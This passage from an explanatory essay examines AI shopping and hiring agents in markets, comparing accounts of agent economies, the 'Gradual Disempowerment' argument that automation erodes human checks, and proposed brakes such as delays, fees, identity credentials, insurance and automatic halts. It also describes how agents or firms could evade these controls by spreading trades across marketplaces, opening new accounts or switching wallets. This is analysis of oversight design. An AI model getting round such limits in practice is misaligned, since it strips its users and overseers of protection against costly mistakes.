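In some proposals, the largest gains come from matching people with jobs, homes or partners. Deferred acceptance, a method from 1962, can match applicants with employers. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps its favourites, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until none of them has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got.

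Few markets use this method, partly because it requires everyone to rank their options, and people don't want to rank 3,000 jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a short description of what its user wants. But the agents in Anthropic's book swap often misjudged which of two books their owners preferred, so a matching system that relied on agents' rankings today would often use the wrong preferences.

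Agents can also make a market worse by making it easier to use. If 1,000 job seekers each send 200 applications instead of 10, employers receive 200,000 applications instead of 10,000 for the same number of jobs. Each applicant has a good reason to send more, but the extra applications make it harder for employers to pick out the right person.

Sellers may respond to better comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare. A hotel could advertise a room at $90 and add a $35 charge on the last page. An agent can find the charge by reading every page, but the hotel can respond by adding more pages. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, which many economists had expected to remove them.

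Sellers could also use what an agent reveals about its user to set a personal price. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove it can afford a camera without disclosing its budget. This would protect the buyer only if the agent didn't also mention the budget in conversation.

Shahidi and colleagues say the net effect on people's welfare is an empirical question. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works at Amazon, which has a commercial interest in how shops treat outside agents. The authors state in the chapter that the views are their own.

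### When a purchase no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things and carry out orders. If AI replaces people in these roles, economies and governments have less reason to serve them. The full argument covers culture and the state, and ends with humanity permanently losing its influence, but the same reasoning applies on a small scale to individual purchases.

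When a company needs a clerk to place an order, the clerk can refuse. The company may not have hired the clerk to prevent fraud, but a clerk who recognises the supplier's address as the manager's house can ask questions. If an agent takes over the job, the company may lose this protection without deciding to.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms in this direction, because those that insist on strict oversight will be slower. They quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who describe companies that complete deals faster "by preferentially engaging with other fully automated companies". A cautious firm might then lose business partners as well as time. If a factory's agent needs a lorry at two in the morning and two hauliers confirm within seconds, a third whose dispatcher starts work at eight will get the job only if its price is low enough to justify the wait.

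That pressure is much weaker when the buyer can wait. A retailer choosing a three-year supplier of shopping carts has little reason to reject the best offer just because it took two days to arrive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, argues that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. The claim about purchases requires a weaker assumption, because today's software can already bid for haulage work without a dispatcher.

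### The case for keeping people in charge

The usual reply is that companies will keep requiring human approval because someone has to answer for the deal. An agent's purchases generally bind the business that uses it, so a finance director who would have to explain a bad $5 million contract has good reason to read it first.

The same reasoning favours dropping the approval for small purchases. Suppose a review costs $3 of a manager's time and stops one bad order in 200, and a bad order wastes half its price. The review saves 0.25 per cent of the price on average, so it pays for itself only on orders above $1,200. A company worried about liability would be sensible to let agents buy the $140 grinder without approval.

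*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest recent case for continued human control. They expect this control to come mostly from market forces, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using, and they want regulation where market forces fall short. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence.

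But the essay doesn't defend approval of every action, which it argues usually becomes a rubber stamp or is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". It favors audits, live monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and reversible actions. Its position on individual approvals is therefore close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, and the main disagreement is about whether other kinds of control will last.

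In a set of slides, Narayanan argues that people adopt technology at human speed, because organisations, laws and norms often have to change first. This is another reason for optimism, since slow adoption would give companies time to develop better controls. However, a company can connect a purchasing agent to its accounts long before it rewrites its approval rules.

### Where the accounts disagree

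Shahidi and colleagues mostly treat the effort of a transaction as a burden, although they also want agents to learn when to consult their users. Kulveit and colleagues see value in human involvement that nobody planned as a safeguard. Both can be right about different companies. A firm could test whether its managers' approval is useful by hiding 20 faulty orders among 1,000 genuine ones. The approval is worth waiting for if managers stop 18 of the faulty orders, but it mostly adds delay if they stop only two.

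The disagreement about competition depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that companies have often competed by cutting safety, which they could do because the harm fell on others. When a firm's own agent overpays for steel, the firm loses money and has a reason to fix the agent. When a consumer's agent misreads a product page, the loss may fall on the consumer or the shop while the developer pays nothing. The consumer may not even notice, as Project Deal suggested. The self-driving example is therefore weak evidence about shopping agents, because a car crash is much easier to see than a folding bike sold for $27 too little.

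The accounts also differ on whether preset limits can replace human attention. The DeepMind group relies on such limits because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

Checking a random sample of purchases afterwards would catch some of the mistakes that a spending limit lets through. If a firm makes 10,000 purchases a month and someone checks 100 at random, an error that affects 3 per cent of purchases has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. A single disastrous purchase has only a 1 per cent chance, so this method works for repeated mistakes but not rare ones.

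### Five possible brakes

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the future of these markets as a design choice. The choices below are easier to make within one marketplace than across all marketplaces.

| Brake | What it could stop | What it costs | How a trader could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate delay | A mistake that someone notices before the deal is final | Missed offers and slow chains of purchases | Use a seller that completes the sale at once |
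| A fee for each request or offer | Mass applications and pointless haggling | Very cheap purchases stop being worthwhile | Move to a platform without fees |
| Agent identity | Anonymous fraud, and banned agents that return | Extra checks and less privacy for honest users | Open new accounts, or trade where nobody checks |
| Insurance | Little directly, though an insurer may demand spending caps | Premiums, and less careful users | Go without cover and charge less |
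| Automatic halt | A faulty agent that keeps buying | Honest purchases that have to wait | Spread the trades across several markets |

A delay is useful only if a person or program checks the purchase during it. Holding every order for ten minutes would give a second program time to compare prices, and give the user time to see a message about an unwanted snowboard. The wait would matter little for office furniture, but a buyer might lose a pair of concert tickets. It would be impractical for an agent that has to buy 300 web pages one after another, because the delays would add up to more than two days.

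Fees work best against congestion. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social networks might charge for each post, and point to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites and now lets them charge AI programs for reading their pages. Such fees are meant to make people pay for the costs they impose on others. If an employer spends 25 cents of staff time reading an application, a 25-cent fee makes the applicant consider that cost. Sending 200 applications would then cost $50, which might deter unemployed applicants as well as careless ones. The fee also wouldn't prevent an agent from overpaying, for example by spending $1,400 on a $1,000 laptop.

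Misconduct is easier to punish when agents and their owners can be identified. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes signed credentials that a marketplace could issue to a reliable seller's agent and that other buyers could check. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might even outlaw transactions with unregistered agents. But Shahidi and colleagues note that a person banned from a platform can open more accounts. Systems that verify each user as a unique human, for instance by scanning an iris, would make this harder, but they would need very wide adoption to make much difference. Even then, people could rent out their identities, and registration would not prevent an agent from making mistakes such as buying the wrong tickets.

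Insurance would cover losses that the other safeguards fail to prevent. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $200, the insurer needs at least 20 cents per purchase, which is affordable for a grinder but not for a one-cent web page. Ordinary insurance relies on most customers not having an accident on the same day, but a fault in a popular model could hit a million users in an hour, so an insurer might exclude the failure that people fear most. The DeepMind group proposes holding a coordinated set of agents liable as a single entity, much like a company. Those agents may own nothing, so insurance could provide the money to compensate their victims.

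Automatic halts act fastest, but they are also the easiest restriction to escape if they apply to only one marketplace. A faulty agent that a shop freezes after 20 orders can place 20 more at each of 50 other shops, for a total of 1,020. A halt applied by the user's bank covers every shop that takes payment from that account, but not purchases from a separate stablecoin wallet. Delays and spending caps also work better when they apply to the buyer's account or wallet rather than to a single shop.

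This helps users who want protection from their own agents, but a business that wants to avoid the rules can choose another bank or wallet. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem between countries, where those that limit AI could fall behind those that don't, and conclude that limits need international coordination.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing their ideas first in small supervised pilots, such as agents that manage a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A pilot could measure how many faulty agents overseers freeze and how many honest ones they freeze by mistake. It would reveal much less about agents evading oversight, because agents on a campus grid have no other grid to move to.
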